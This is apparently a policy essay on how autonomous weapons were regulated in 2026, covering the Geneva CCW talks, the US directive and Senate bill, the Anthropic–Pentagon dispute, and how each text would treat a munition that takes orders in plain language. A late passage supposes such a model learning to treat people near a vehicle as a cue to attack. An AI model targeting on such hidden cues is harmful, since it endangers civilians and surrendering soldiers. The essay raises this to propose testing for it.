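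In December, one paragraph said that states "shall refrain" from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, but In den Bosch thought that "should" would weaken duties states already have. He cut the paragraph on 3 September, as he explained in a session recorded in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). More changes followed, and Austria later complained that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the result "significantly watered down".

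Some governments that joined the consensus also interpret the report narrowly. A United Nations transcript from the last day records Türkiye's understanding that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and don't require constant direct control. Türkiye added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

### Who wanted a treaty

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol at the review conference. Austria had argued in September that another mandate merely to deliberate "will not solve any outstanding issues". The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It calls human control important but wants each state to choose its form, which would let a state approve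 almost any arrangement of its own.

Other positions fell in between. China supported further rules within the CCW, as long as everyone could accept the mandate. Britain praised the experts' report and asked for a new mandate with broad support, but did not call for treaty negotiations. France said it could live with the text of 3 September and reminded the others that the text was not a treaty. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the committee preparing this part of the conference, called the adopted report a solid foundation for future work.

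The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference defended its outcome as a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the failure to agree on an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate diluted and said it would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people. The ambassador has a point, because the experts previously had only to formulate elements and must now draft an instrument. But they still decide by consensus, so the governments that prevented a treaty mandate in 2026 can prevent one again in 2028.

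Support for negotiations has grown, though the published counts measure different things. In September 2025, 42 states, including France and Germany, declared that the experts' draft was ready for negotiation. Britain did not join them, which Article 36 complained about in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 parties to the CCW. Its November figure of 98, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is broader, as Jurist describes it as covering states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

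The 66 parties are two more than half of the 128 parties to the CCW. Under the CCW, a majority can require a conference to negotiate a new protocol, and Just Security wrote in August that supporters probably had enough votes. A protocol would bind only the states that accept it. Supporters could also move the talks to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, or start a separate process. In December 2024 the Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Such resolutions don't bind states, and so far they have encouraged the Geneva talks without replacing them. A later one, resolution 80/57, reaffirms that nobody may use a weapon that can't comply with the law of armed conflict, a principle even Russia accepts.

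A treaty without the main military powers could still have some effect. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but most other states did, and many destroyed their stocks. Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban this way, because inspectors can count mines but can't tell from a drone's casing whether its software selects targets. Just Security warns that rival sets of rules could make it harder for NATO allies to fight together.

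### The American directive and Congress

Until a treaty exists, the directive on autonomous weapons is the main text that governs how the United States builds them. The 2023 edition doesn't prohibit any kind of autonomous weapon outright. For most of them it requires two reviews:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the project, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps attacks within a set time and area, and limits the consequences of failure. They also need a plan for testing and a preliminary legal review.
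2. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research chief. The reviewers then need test results instead of plans, along with evidence that operators can understand the weapon and have the training to use it. Lawyers carry out a final review.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. According to Just Security, his order calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The deadline fell on 3 September, the day In den Bosch circulated his revised draft in Geneva. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, or which parts of the review a new edition of the directive would keep.

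Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that he feared the Pentagon would act before thinking through the consequences. He argued that if AI lets a government take people out of the kill chain, both killing and going to war become easier. Michael Horowitz, who led the previous revision of the directive, was less worried because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. That is a good reason to expect reliable weapons, but a weapon that reliably hits the kind of target it was designed for can still hit the wrong one. The Pentagon replied that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further action from an operator.

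Congress could make parts of the policy harder to change. By July a Senate panel had approved rules on military AI, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). They were part of the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill, which would:

- forbid the use of AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon;
- forbid its use to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States;
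- forbid its use to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment";
- write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, and require the Pentagon to report incidents and share its safety tests with Congress.

The third rule would extend the American standard from weapons to software that helps plan attacks, such as Maven. Like the directive, it doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that new technology may make any detailed rule obsolete within six months. At the end of August the House and Senate still had separate texts of the bill. Both texts also contained a requirement that people keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, and plans for a new command for robotic and autonomous systems.

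In October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the Pentagon's own version of that command, an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

Companies can restrict the use of their models by contract, as Anthropic tried to do in 2026. In January Hegseth issued a memorandum calling for an "AI-first" force, and the Pentagon began to insist that suppliers accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, which already supplied Claude to the military, refused to give up two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

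On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. The attack on Iran began the next day, while Claude was still running in Maven.

Anthropic opposed the use of its AI in autonomous weapons mainly because it thought the AI wasn't reliable enough, not on principle. The Pentagon replied that an elected government should decide which lawful operations to conduct, and that commanders can't depend on a supplier's permission in a crisis. It also said it had no plans for the uses Anthropic feared.

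The Pentagon is right that a supplier shouldn't choose a country's military policy, but manufacturers often set limits on what their products can safely do. An aircraft maker that warns that a wing will fail above a certain load isn't setting military policy. Anthropic's restriction resembled such a warning as long as its models were too unreliable. However, an air force may decide to exceed the load at its own risk, and Anthropic's terms didn't leave that decision to the customer. If the models become reliable enough, the company would need a different argument for keeping the restriction.

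OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI says its models run only in the cloud, it controls the safety software around them, and some of its security-cleared staff stay involved. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI argued that running only in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on board.

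As long as the radio link lasts, though, a model in a data centre can select the target. The contract's clause on human control may not prevent this. OpenAI says that its contract refers to the policies in force when it signed, so a looser directive would not weaken the contract. But the 2023 directive requires human judgment, not human control, and lets an autonomous weapon go ahead once senior officials approve it. A weapon they approved might therefore fall outside the clause.

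Anthropic sued the government in March. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against the company. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a supply-chain designation made under a different law while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

### What Trump and Xi left unwritten

In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no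 written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

In November 2024, by contrast, the US and Chinese governments' written accounts of a meeting between Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would be a weak rule even in writing, because an officer who approves 1,000 recommendations without checking them is still "involved" in every decision.

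### Three texts and one munition

The texts from Geneva, the Red Cross and Washington would have quite different implications for a weapon that takes orders in ordinary language. No official body has ruled on such a weapon. The table applies each text to four orders, assuming that the munition that received the order about the hospital can accept any target description. Its second column uses the experts' December draft and In den Bosch's September explanation of the final definition.

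| Order | Experts' draft | With the Red Cross additions | US directive (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Destroy the radar vehicle now parked at the ford" | Probably outside the definition, because a person chose the target | Probably outside the definition | Semi-autonomous when used this way |
| "Destroy air-defence vehicles east of the river, but nothing near the hospital" | Allowed if users can anticipate and limit the effects | Allowed on the same condition | Allowed after senior review |
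| "Destroy any civilian lorry that is carrying ammunition" | Allowed on the same condition | Forbidden | Allowed after senior review |
| "Attack anyone with a rifle in the orchard" | Allowed on the same condition | Forbidden | Allowed after senior review |

The experts' definition classifies weapons by what they can do, regardless of what their makers designed them for. It makes an exception for a "specific group of targets", which In den Bosch stated for the record means a group that people have determined, such as a particular formation. If people name only a class, such as "air-defence vehicles east of the river", and the weapon picks targets from it, the definition covers the weapon, however carefully a commander words the order.

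Ireland still saw a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer and further the weapon operates. The radar vehicle at the ford may have left by the time the munition arrives, and another may have taken its place. Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", to make clear that a person had determined each one, according to a United Nations transcript. South Korea was willing to accept the chair's wording with a shared understanding of what it meant. That understanding is useful, but because it is in the meeting's record, it may carry less weight than words in the text.

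**Types of target.** ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions. The first would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian lorry is a lawful target only while someone uses it for military purposes. A lorry carrying ammunition might unload it and pick up vegetables before the munition strikes, whereas a tank normally remains a military objective. This restriction is more important for weapons that use a language model, because an order in words can describe a lorry's cargo, which a list of radar signals can't do.

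The second addition would ban weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. The Red Cross argues that such weapons would endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces would use them and armed groups would acquire them. A model that reliably recognised surrender would weaken the first objection, but not the concerns about police and armed groups.

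The ban covers weapons "designed or used" in this way, so a munition that accepts any description would probably need software that rejects orders to attack people. That might not be enough, because a model ordered to find air-defence vehicles could learn to treat soldiers standing around a lorry as evidence that the lorry belongs to a battery. The presence of people would then help trigger the attack, although the order mentioned only vehicles. Testers could check for this by removing the soldiers from the images and seeing whether the model still attacks.

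The experts' draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. A commander who doesn't know what distance the model will treat as "near the hospital" can't properly anticipate the harm. The order would therefore be much easier to defend if the commander had approved a protected circle around the hospital on a map before launch.

The rule against changing mission parameters in flight works as a second safeguard for the hospital only if somebody has stated the limit precisely. A model that attacks 300 metres from the hospital has changed a parameter of "500 metres", but the same attack could be defended as consistent with a parameter of "near".

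According to the ICRC, the July draft required autonomous weapons to work in a predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable way. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed legal terms. On 3 September, In den Bosch kept the terms and added clarifications, but his later summary of the adopted report mentions only that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, which is a lower standard. For example, operators might learn from trials that a munition avoids hospitals without anyone knowing what in the image makes it do so.

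A strict explainability rule could forbid most weapons that rely on a large neural network, whether or not they use language, while a lax one might accept any explanation the model writes about itself. The American wording rules out accepting the model's explanation in this way, but doesn't specify how complete an explanation personnel must be able to give.

The US directive forbids none of the four orders, but its testing requirements would put the heaviest practical burden on this munition. Reviewers must confirm that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, and significant software changes require new tests. If each version needed 30,000 trials without an error, as in the earlier example, an army could hardly replace its model every month.

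Testing could become manageable if the weapon accepted only orders in a fixed form, with blanks for the type of target, the area, the time limit, and the distance to keep from a named place. Ordinary software can enforce the area, the time and the distance. If the form permitted 20 types of vehicle, for example, testers would mainly have to establish that the model recognises those 20, and the commander could no longer give the weapon an order that nobody had tested.
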